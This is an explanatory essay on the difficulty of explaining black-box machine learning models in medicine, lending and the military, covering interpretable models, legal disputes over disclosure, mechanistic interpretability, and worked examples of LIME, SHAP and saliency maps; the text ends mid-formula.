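# Why Black-Box Machine Learning Models Are Hard to Explain in Medicine, Finance and the Military

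## What counts as a black box, an explanation and a high-stakes decision

In machine learning, developers build a computer program by fitting it to past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. Hospitals use such programs to estimate a patient's risk of cancer, lenders to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and armed forces to pick out vehicles and people in surveillance images. The doctor, loan officer or commander who acts on the output has to answer for it, but often cannot trace how the program produced it. Such a program is commonly called a black box, and people usually try to remedy the problem by asking for an explanation. Both "black box" and "explanation" are used to mean several different things, which causes many of the disagreements about them.

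### How training produces a model

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 past loans. Each record lists details about the borrower, such as income, age and existing debt, and whether the borrower repaid. The details used as input are called features. A model is a formula that turns the features of a case into a prediction, here the probability of default. The formula contains adjustable numbers, and setting them is called training. In a common procedure, a computer starts with arbitrary values, makes a prediction for every past loan, measures how far the predictions are from what happened, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times. Formally, the goal is to find the model f, within some family of models, with the smallest average error (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ), where z₁ to zₙ are the past cases. The developer then tests the finished model on cases not used in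 training.

Nobody writes down a reason at any point in this process. A feature can get a large weight because it correlated with default in the records, whether or not it helps cause default.

### From easy to hard to follow

Logistic regression is among the easiest models to follow. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability with a fixed curve: p = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)). Anyone who has the weights can redo the calculation with a calculator. Radiologists use the Brock model, a logistic regression, to estimate how likely a nodule (a small spot in the lung) is to be cancerous. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's developers analysed 7,008 nodules from 2,537 people. Its features include age, sex, family history, emphysema and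 the size, type and position of the nodule.

A short decision tree or list of rules is at least as easy to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a list of three rules that a computer derived from Florida court data. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, having two earlier offences changes the prediction for a 22-year-old but not for a 40-year-old.

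Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, combine the outputs of hundreds of trees. A person could read any one tree, but the prediction comes from all of them together. Deep networks are even harder to understand. They pass the input through many layers of arithmetic, each using the results of the one before, and may hold millions of adjustable numbers. When the input is an image, the features are the brightness values of single pixels, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a pixel is of no use on its own. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are very large deep networks that predict the next fragment of a text. They can write out a reason for their own answer, but that reason is also an output of the same network, and a reader cannot assume that it records how the answer arose.

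Size matters as well as type. Rudin mentions methods that produce trees with 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate, and a person can keep only about seven things in mind at once. An interpretable model is therefore a model whose form the developer has restricted so that people can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin and colleagues express the restriction as an extra term in the training formula: the computer minimises the average error plus C times a penalty, for instance a penalty on every additional rule, and the developer chooses C according to how much accuracy a simpler model is worth. (Whether such a model costs any accuracy at all is a separate dispute.)

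### Too complex, or secret

Rudin uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand and for a model whose owner keeps it secret. The two cases need different remedies, and publishing a model fully solves only the problem of secrecy.

Idaho's Medicaid programme called its method for setting care budgets a trade secret. It had cut the yearly budgets of people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, some by 20 or 30 per cent, and a lawyer had asked how it calculated the figures. Courthouse News reported that the plaintiffs' complaint described the method as a "black box". *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) gives the lawyer's account of the method, in which an assessor typed the answers from an interview into an Excel spreadsheet that produced a dollar amount. Within weeks of a class action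 being filed for about 4,000 people, a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. Experts for the plaintiffs then found that the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because of errors before deriving the formula, which also had basic statistical flaws. In 2016 the court held that the formula violated due process.

This account comes from one side, though the court did rule for that side on the formula. The lawyer said testing the formula cost about $50,000, and when he questioned officials under oath, each thought somebody else understood the calculation. Still, once the formula was disclosed, people with the right training could analyze it.

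Publication did much less to explain Sybil, a deep network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan. Its developers, Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues, made the model public in *Sybil*. It predicts well. In one of their tests of one-year predictions, they paired scans from people who went on to develop cancer with scans from people who did not, and Sybil scored the first higher in about 92 of 100 pairs. Yet *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, which discusses Sybil and a similar network, calls it unclear what features of the image they have captured. Anyone can download all the numbers that make up Sybil, but those numbers do not show what these features are.

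To learn more, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) had to experiment. In *Auditing Sybil*, they used a second network to replace parts of a scan with realistic substitutes, then ran Sybil again and recorded how the predicted risk changed. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes stuck to the chest. Such electrodes are a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it elsewhere. A shortcut can fail under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, for example because a new hospital attaches electrodes to different kinds of patients.

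The finding rests on partly synthetic scans. Two radiologists did no better than chance at telling 20 synthetic patches from 20 real ones, but those patches showed healthy tissue, so the test only indirectly supports the result about electrodes. Sybil's openness did give the auditors a starting point, because they could use its attention maps to choose which regions to replace. These maps are internal values that mark the parts of a scan with the most influence on later layers. A commercial deep network can be a black box in both senses, and publishing it would put outsiders in about the same position as with Sybil.

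### Four questions about one refused loan

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) broadly defines an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand. Everyday use of the word is even broader.

Suppose a bank uses a boosted-tree model with 60 features to assess a woman's loan application. The model estimates that she has a 14 per cent chance of default. The bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent, so it rejects her, and she asks why.

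The bank might tell her that, across all applicants, debt relative to income has the most influence on the model's output. Researchers call this a global explanation because it describes how the model works in general. It may be true but irrelevant to her, since she has hardly any debt.

She more likely wants to know why the model gave this output for her, which is a local explanation. In her case, two changes of address in the past year raised her figure from 8 to 14 per cent. Nobody can work that out by reading hundreds of trees, so the bank would need a post-hoc explanation, an account of a finished model's output produced by a separate procedure. One kind is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in one output. A popular choice for this number is the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. Another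 kind is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the outputs of the complex one. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes both a decision tree that approximates the whole black box and a linear formula that approximates it only near one case. All of these explanations need to be checked for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour.

People can ask about even a single output in more than one way. "Why was I refused?" and "Why was I refused when my neighbour got the loan?" need different answers, and *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) makes the same point about any two similar cases. The applicant might also ask for a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened to the same case had something been different. For example, if she had moved only once, the model would have given 9 per cent and she would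 have had the loan. The counterfactual does not by itself give her recourse, an action that could change an unfavourable decision. She cannot undo a move, though she may be able to wait a year and apply again.

None of this explains why people who move twice in a year default more often. Perhaps losing a job leads people both to move and to miss payments. In that case, moving does not itself raise the risk of default, and an applicant who moved to take a better job has little in common with the people behind the pattern. Rudin likewise distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. Answering questions about the world requires assumptions about causes, which researchers often set out in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Such a graph helps researchers distinguish observing that someone has moved from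 intervening to make them move. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and is written do(X = x).

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes a justification, which tells people why a decision is good, from an account of how the decision was made. The bank could defend its policy by pointing out that one in seven past borrowers with scores like hers defaulted, and that it loses money at that rate, but this would not explain her score. Even if the bank described the calculation accurately, the refusal might still be wrong if a clerk entered one of the moves by mistake or if the law forbids using addresses in this way.

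A dispute in Austria shows how easily disclosing an algorithm can be confused with explaining a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the Swiss legal site CDBF, a Vienna court considered that he should receive at least the data, the mathematical formula behind the score and the values that went into it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. The EU court suggested telling him how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

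### When the stakes are high

Explaining a model matters more for some decisions than for others. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can do severe, hard-to-reverse harm to someone who did not choose the model.

Canada's federal government scores the severity and reversibility of automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, including a decision's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. The score places a system on one of four levels. An earlier version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the typical effects at Level I as "reversible and brief" and at Level IV as "irreversible and perpetual".

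Rudin is concerned with who bears the harm. A prisoner may serve extra years because somebody typed a wrong entry into a complicated risk score, while the company that sells the score loses nothing, so it has little incentive to make the score easy to check. The harm also falls on the patient rather than the seller when a network misses a cancer, and on the family inside when a model wrongly marks a building as a target. By contrast, Rudin and colleagues see little need for interpretability in choosing advertisements, or in outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a doctor can check and correct the outline. Many decisions fall between these extremes. A customer who loses a €10 phone contract suffers little harm, but had no more say in the scoring method than a prisoner has.

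### Who asks

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that explanations serve many functions and audiences, and one explanation rarely suits them all. Developers want explanations that help them find and repair faults such as Sybil's electrodes, and they can use technical detail that would be useless to a patient.

Users, the people who act on a model's output, need to know when to depart from it. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score of re-arrest risk that American judges consult. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Such a judge is a human in the loop, a person who must approve, or can reject, a model's output before it takes effect. This arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

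People affected by a decision mostly want to contest it or get a better one. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues on behalf of European consumer groups that people cannot challenge an error if they cannot learn why an algorithm denied them credit, insurance or housing. Regulators ask about a system as a whole, and need access to it more than a summary. Canada's directive therefore reserves the government's right to test proprietary components in an audit and to let outside reviewers test them.

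Courts have to decide what the people affected by a decision may see. Under the Austrian judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the court or the supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho required the state to plan a way for participants to see every part of their assessment that they needed to challenge a cut.

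## Why a complex model has no short and accurate explanation

A developer who has every number in a model, or a court that has ordered a company to disclose them, still has to turn those numbers into an explanation a person can understand. Several properties of complex models make this difficult, each in a different way, and they often occur together.

### Size

A person who spent one second on each multiplication would need more than eleven days to follow a single prediction through a network with a million weights. She would have checked the arithmetic but would hardly know more about why the output was high.

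Size alone does not rule out a short explanation. A network with a million weights might only compute the average of two features, which one sentence could describe exactly. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, therefore measures a model by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. No general procedure can calculate this length, so a developer who has no short, exact description of a large network usually cannot tell whether none exists or nobody has found one yet.

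### Interactions

If a model with 20 features has no interactions, a person can describe it as the sum of 20 separate effects. If the features interact, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and 1,048,575 combinations of one or more features in all. Most models use only some of these. For example, a boosted-tree model whose trees make at most three splits on any path cannot combine more than three features at a time, but that still leaves 1,350 combinations, far more than anyone can keep in mind.

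A common kind of chart can miss an interaction completely. Suppose a hospital's model predicts the risk of a complication from two features, whether a patient gets drug A and whether the patient gets drug B. The model gives a risk of 0.1 to patients who get exactly one drug and 0.5 to patients who get neither or both. Doctors give each drug to half the patients, independently of the other drug.

| | Without drug B | With drug B | Average |
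|---|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| With drug A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

To show the effect of drug A, an analyst might draw a partial dependence curve. She sets drug A to "no" for every patient, leaves drug B as recorded, and averages the model's outputs. She then repeats this with drug A set to "yes". Both averages are 0.3, so the curve is flat, and so is the curve for drug B. A doctor who saw only these curves would conclude that neither drug matters, although the two drugs completely determine the output.

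Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the closest approximation to the model, in squared error, that any sum of one-feature effects can give. The remaining error is due to interactions. They measure how much of the model the sum reproduces as R² = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X)), where f is the model and g is the sum of the curves. In the two-drug model, g is 0.3 for every patient and f always differs from it by 0.2, so the numerator and denominator are both 0.04 and R² is zero.

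Real models are rarely this extreme. Selbæk and Hammer trained four kinds of black-box model on 13 real datasets. On average, the summed curves reproduced about 70 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs for new cases. This may be good enough for an overview of a model, but it gives little assurance about a particular patient, because the remaining 30 per cent could be concentrated in a few unusual people.

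The two-drug model has a short and exact explanation: the output is 0.1 with exactly one drug and 0.5 otherwise. So the interaction is a problem only for explanations that treat one feature at a time. Anyone can find this explanation by trying all four combinations of the two drugs, but 20 drugs would have 1,048,576 combinations, and there may be no short explanation that covers them all.

### Correlated features

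The proof that summed curves are the best of their kind assumes independent features, which real records seldom have. In a loan model, for example, age and years in employment are related. To plot the employment curve at 30 years, an analyst sets years in employment to 30 for every applicant, including the 22-year-olds, and averages the model's outputs. That average includes predictions for 22-year-olds with 30 years of employment, who do not exist and so were not in the training data.

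Selbæk and Hammer tested how much this matters on synthetic data with controlled correlations between features. At a correlation of 0.85, the summed curves reproduced about 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs of two tree ensembles, but only 54 per cent for a neural network and 62 per cent for another smooth model. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that smooth models give inflated or deflated outputs for impossible combinations of features, whereas a tree ensemble can only return values within the range it learned from real cases. They did not test this explanation directly.

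Correlation also makes it unclear which feature a model uses. Suppose income and income tax rise and fall exactly together in a bank's records. A model that uses only income can then give the same output for every past borrower as a model that uses only tax, so an explanation that named either feature would fit those outputs equally well. An analyst with access to the model could change one feature while holding the other fixed, but she would again be testing it on applicants who do not exist.

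### Units that serve many concepts

Reading a deep network's intermediate results, instead of comparing its inputs with its outputs, might avoid these problems if each result had a clear meaning. Each layer of the network consists of neurons, small units that each compute one number. If one neuron responded only to ragged nodule edges and another only to emphysema, a radiologist could read off what the network had found in a scan.

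Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

Suppose, for example, that a network has two neurons and represents three concepts. Ragged edges activate the first neuron, emphysema activates the second, and a scar activates both. An observer who looks only at the first neuron cannot tell ragged edges from a scar. Looking at both neurons still does not distinguish a scar from ragged edges together with emphysema. If ragged edges and emphysema rarely occur together in the training data, the network loses little accuracy from this overlap. In a real network, the patterns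 extend over thousands of neurons, and researchers have to find a pattern before they can name it. As Barez and colleagues point out, some patterns may match no concept that people have a word for.

Researchers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. Many believe individual neurons are unreadable, so they use special tools to look for a network's concepts. Others study circuits, the sets of connected units that together produce a behaviour. *ADAG* (2026) cites a result by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of plain neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of extracted concepts. A small circuit is easier to interpret because it has fewer units, but its neurons can still be polysemantic.

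### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation of a black box can be fully accurate. Her argument has three premises:

1. An explanation that was perfectly faithful to the model would equal the model, and nobody would need the original any more.
2. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. A user who cannot tell which inputs those are cannot rely on the explanation.

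She concludes that such a user cannot trust the black box either, since the explanation was supposed to be the reason for trusting it.

Rao gives a formal argument that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for at least one input. Suppose the explanation is itself a function from inputs to outputs, and the shortest program that computes it is shorter than the shortest program that computes the model. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model. That program would then be shorter than the model's shortest program, which is a contradiction.

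The proof is sound, but it establishes less than Rudin needs. It does not show whether the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten or one in a billion. Its definition of a complex model is one that no short program can reproduce, so a network with millions of weights may not qualify. The proof also applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. Rao shows separately that an explanation of the model's behaviour near one case can be much simpler and still accurate there.

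Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They consider explanations from which a computer could recover all of a model's behaviour, and prove that, up to small terms,

(expected prediction error) + (length of the explanation) ≥ E[C(Y | X)].

Here the error is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts the right outputs, and C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output Y from the input X. If the right outputs are long and complex, a model that predicts them well cannot have a short and completely faithful explanation. The inequality therefore strongly limits how short such an explanation can be for programs that write text or generate images, but hardly limits it for a model that only predicts whether a borrower will default, because the right-hand side is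 tiny when the answer is a single yes or no.

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This points to the main objection to Rudin's argument, that a summary can be incomplete without being false. Only an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model has to be wrong somewhere. For example, the statement "The model's average output is higher for applicants with more debt" may be entirely true of a credit model, even though it leaves out almost everything about it.

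Rudin accepts part of this. She suggests calling such outputs "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations, since many of them correctly report how predictions vary with the features. But she still worries that they omit what the user needs. The average risk in the two-drug model is 0.3 with or without drug A, but a doctor who concluded that drug A makes no difference would harm patients. Rudin also gives an example from image recognition, in which heat maps showed the regions of a picture that a network relied on for two possible labels, Siberian husky and flute. The maps looked almost the same for both. They may have shown the right regions, but they could not explain why the network would label the picture a husky.

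### What 90 per cent agreement is worth

Rudin considers an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, a user cannot trust any of them.

The agreement rate can be even less reassuring than she suggests. Suppose a bank's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate model that approves everyone agrees with the bank's model in 900 cases, or 90 per cent, but it is wrong about all 100 refused applicants, the people who would ask for a reason. The overall rate is of little use to them unless the bank also reports the rate among refusals.

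However, the bank can often find out where the surrogate fails, because it has both models and can check whether they agree on a given applicant. If they disagree, it can withhold the explanation. Rudin's premise that users cannot tell where an explanation is wrong therefore applies much more to the applicant, who has neither model, than to the bank.

Comparing two models' outputs does not show whether the models compute them in the same way. In an example Rudin discusses, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS re-arrest scores, found that race had an effect in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only those two factors, though she cannot confirm this because its owner keeps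 it secret. If she is right, the explanation "you were rated high-risk because you are black" would predict the scores fairly well but misstate how COMPAS computes them. COMPAS could still treat black defendants unfairly, but the remedy would be different.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that a person who contests a decision by refuting the output of LIME or SHAP, two popular tools for feature attribution, has refuted only an approximation of the model. A court therefore has good reason not to treat the approximation as the bank's reasoning. A counterfactual, such as the one about the loan applicant's changes of address, is also short, but it is a claim about the model itself, and an auditor can test it by changing the entry and running the model again.

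### Reading the network itself

Leonelli also notes that Rudin's alternative, using an interpretable model from the start, is not available for language models, because no decision tree can perform the same tasks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the computations inside a trained network to try to work out how they produce its behaviour. A successful account would show how the network arrives at an output, which a surrogate model is not guaranteed to do.

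Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that their company, Anthropic, was selling at the time. Because the model's neurons are polysemantic, they trained a replacement, made of 30 million units, for large parts of it. Few of these units are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name. For each prompt, the researchers added terms to correct the replacement's errors. They then calculated how strongly the active units influenced one another, removed the weak links, and manually grouped units with similar meanings. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

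In one test, researchers asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. In the diagram, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to favour Austin. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas pattern in the original model and activated the California pattern. The model then answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it identifies the state as an intermediate step. The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so even this simple question involved two routes at once.

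By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method's diagrams for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In about half of the model's rhyming poems that they studied, they found units for the planned rhyme word that were active before the line began. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had not planned the rhyme or their tools had missed the plan. They concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

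Some of the work has since become easier. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to label the units, which otherwise takes a lot of human labour, but somebody still has to check the labels. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field in 2026, still find that many behaviours lack a full explanation and that the methods are hard to apply to the largest models. Building a replacement for a model with nine billion weights can already take thousands of hours of processor time.

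Replacement models also have a problem close to the one Rudin describes. A replacement model can give the same outputs as the original through different internal steps, so researchers may find mechanisms in it that the original lacks. Experiments on the original, such as the one with California, reduce this risk for the steps they test. Even careful work on small networks has needed repeated correction. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of how small networks solve a type of abstract algebra problem. Another group argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete.

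A doctor could not yet use such an explanation when treating a patient. Most of these methods explain how a model chose one fragment of text, but a written assessment of a patient contains hundreds of fragments. Large-scale studies of convolutional networks, which are commonly used to read images, remain limited. An opposing expert in court could also ask how often the method is wrong, and the field has no accepted standard for measuring that.

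Failing to find a mechanism is especially weak evidence that it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding none should reduce suspicion only slightly. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state which part of a network they searched, rather than claim that a mechanism does not exist. If a lender searched its model this way and found nothing related to ethnicity, the model might still use it.

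## What feature attribution methods compute and where they mislead

A bank that cannot follow its model's internal steps can still run the model as often as it likes and see how the output responds to different inputs. Feature attribution methods summarise these responses as one number per feature. LIME and SHAP work on almost any kind of model, while saliency maps are used for images. The results usually appear as a bar chart or a coloured overlay on a picture. The numbers often measure something other than the effect of changing each feature, though they are easy to read that way.

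### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near that case. One of their examples is a model that sorts posts from internet discussion groups into two classes, Christianity and atheism. To explain why the model put a particular post under atheism, an analyst takes these steps:

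1. Treat the post as a list of words, each of which can be present or absent. In a photograph, patches of similar neighbouring pixels take the place of words.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, deleting a different random selection of words from each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of atheism.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post. The analyst chooses the width σ, and a small σ means that only very similar copies count.
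5. Fit a linear formula that uses at most, say, ten words, by minimising the sum of weight × (model's output − formula's output)² over all copies.

The coefficients of this formula are the attributions. Using 5,000 copies to explain one output of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

LIME can expose serious faults in a model. The model in the example classified 94 per cent of test posts correctly, but LIME gave high attributions to words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried this kind of model on ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent. They also applied LIME to models simple enough that they could see which words each one used, and LIME identified more than 90 per cent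 of those words.

However, the attributions depend on σ. In the two-drug model from the previous section, the risk is 0.1 with exactly one drug and 0.5 with neither or both. Suppose a patient takes both drugs, and the analyst runs each of the four combinations once, giving weight w, which σ determines, to a copy with one drug removed and w² to the copy with both removed. The fitted coefficient for each drug is then 0.4 × (1 − w)/(1 + w). If all copies count equally (w = 1), each drug gets zero. With w = 0.5 each gets 0.13, and with w = 0.1 each gets 0.33, although the model and the patient are the same.

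As w approaches zero, the coefficient approaches 0.4, which is exactly how much the model's output falls if the patient stops one drug. But the fitted formula then implies that stopping both drugs would cut the risk by 0.8, to an impossible −0.3, whereas the model's output would not change if the patient stopped both. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest telling users how well the formula fits. They also point out that the choice of parts limits what LIME can find. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", deleting patches of the picture will not reveal that the model responds to the overall tint.

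### SHAP and the Shapley formula

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this rule to a model's features and named the method SHAP.

Let v(S) be the model's expected output when the features in the set S have the patient's values and the others are absent. With no features present, v is the baseline, the model's average output. The Shapley value of feature i is

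φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected output when i joins them.

For the patient on both drugs, the baseline is 0.3. Including only one drug in the calculation leaves the expected output at 0.3, because the method averages over the other drug, which half of all patients take. Including both raises the output to 0.5.

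| Order | Drug A adds | Drug B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 0.2 |
| B first, then A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So each drug gets a Shapley value of +0.1, and adding both to the average risk of 0.3 gives the patient's risk of 0.5. These values correctly divide the gap between this patient's risk and the average, but they don't measure the effect of changing the treatment. In the model, stopping one drug lowers the risk by 0.4, and stopping both changes nothing. A doctor who reads the Shapley values as treatment effects might conclude that stopping one drug would lower the risk by 0.1 and stopping both by 0.2.

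Lundberg and Lee give a mathematical reason for preferring Shapley values. Among all methods that explain an output as a baseline plus one number per feature, they prove that only Shapley values have three properties:

- The numbers add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

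This theorem does not show that one number per feature is enough to describe an output, and none of the properties concerns how changing a feature affects the output.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" shows that an analyst can calculate Shapley values with a regression like LIME's, using different weights. A copy of the case that keeps s of its n features and has the rest replaced gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. These weights are symmetric, so a copy that keeps only one feature counts as much as a copy that loses only one. LIME gives little weight to copies far from the case. SHAP does not reduce the weight for distance, so its numbers can depend heavily on how the model treats people very different from the person whose prediction is being explained.

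SHAP does better as an overview of a whole model than the example of the two-drug patient might suggest. On real data with correlated features, Selbæk and Hammer could reconstruct more of their models' outputs from SHAP values than from any of the three other methods they compared, including LIME.

### What to put in place of an absent feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to fill in a value, and the choice of value can change the explanation. Suppose a bank's risk score is an applicant's debt ratio, standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bank also records the average debt ratio in the applicant's postcode, standardised in the same way. The score does not use this postcode average, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the applicant's own ratio. One applicant has the value 1 for both features, so her score is 1 and the baseline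 is 0.

When her debt ratio is absent, the analyst can fill it in from the conditional distribution by averaging over applicants whose postcode average is also 1. If the two features are linearly related, their expected debt ratio is 0.8. The analyst can instead draw a debt ratio from all applicants, regardless of postcode, and the expected value is 0.

| How absent features are filled in | v(debt only) | v(postcode only) | v(both) | Share of debt | Share of postcode |
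|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the conditional distribution | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Independently | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With conditional filling, the postcode adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. This share measures the information the postcode gives about the score, since someone who knew only the applicant's postcode average would be right to expect a score of 0.8. Independent filling measures how the score responds to the value the bank enters into the formula, and changing the postcode value doesn't change the score.

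Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional distribution, but because it is hard to calculate, they approximate it by assuming that features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020) argue that the approximation is the right definition and the conditional version is a mistake. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the program's output, however the real characteristics affect one another. To find the effect of one entry, one should therefore intervene on it and let the other entries vary as they normally do. The expected output after this intervention, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], equals the average output when the other entries are drawn independently of the fixed one. Conditioning on the entry's observed value would instead change the distribution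 of the entries that correlate with it, and so mix their effects with its own.

This is convincing if the question is what the program does with its inputs. Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where they took a feature's true attribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Independent filling came much closer to this result. But Lundberg and Lee's formula gives exactly the same result for a linear model with independent features, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

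Independent filling, like a partial dependence curve, can run the model on combinations of features that no real applicant has. Conditional filling avoids this, and would also show a regulator that a score carries information about neighbourhoods, but not that the bank's formula uses them.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for how the features affect one another. If the postcode average influenced people's own debt ratios, and nothing else linked the two, the shares would be 0.6 and 0.4. If the influence ran only in the other direction, they would be 1 and 0. If a bank reports a "SHAP value" of 0.4 for postcode, its customer learns very little unless the bank also explains how it filled in the absent features.

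### Saliency maps

An image classifier calculates a score for every label and chooses the label with the highest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) measured how quickly the score S for one label changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. For a grey picture I, the saliency of pixel (i, j) is the absolute value of the derivative, |∂S/∂Iᵢⱼ|. For a colour picture, it is the largest of the values for red, green and blue. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the derivatives for all pixels.

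Saliency maps do contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to enter a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, with a network trained only on image labels, without marked object positions. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained with marked positions.

But a derivative only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose a score equals a feature's value up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the feature's value is 2, the derivative is zero, but removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score.

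Integrated Gradients, a later method, deals with both problems by adding up derivatives along a straight path from a baseline picture to the real one. The attribution of feature j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

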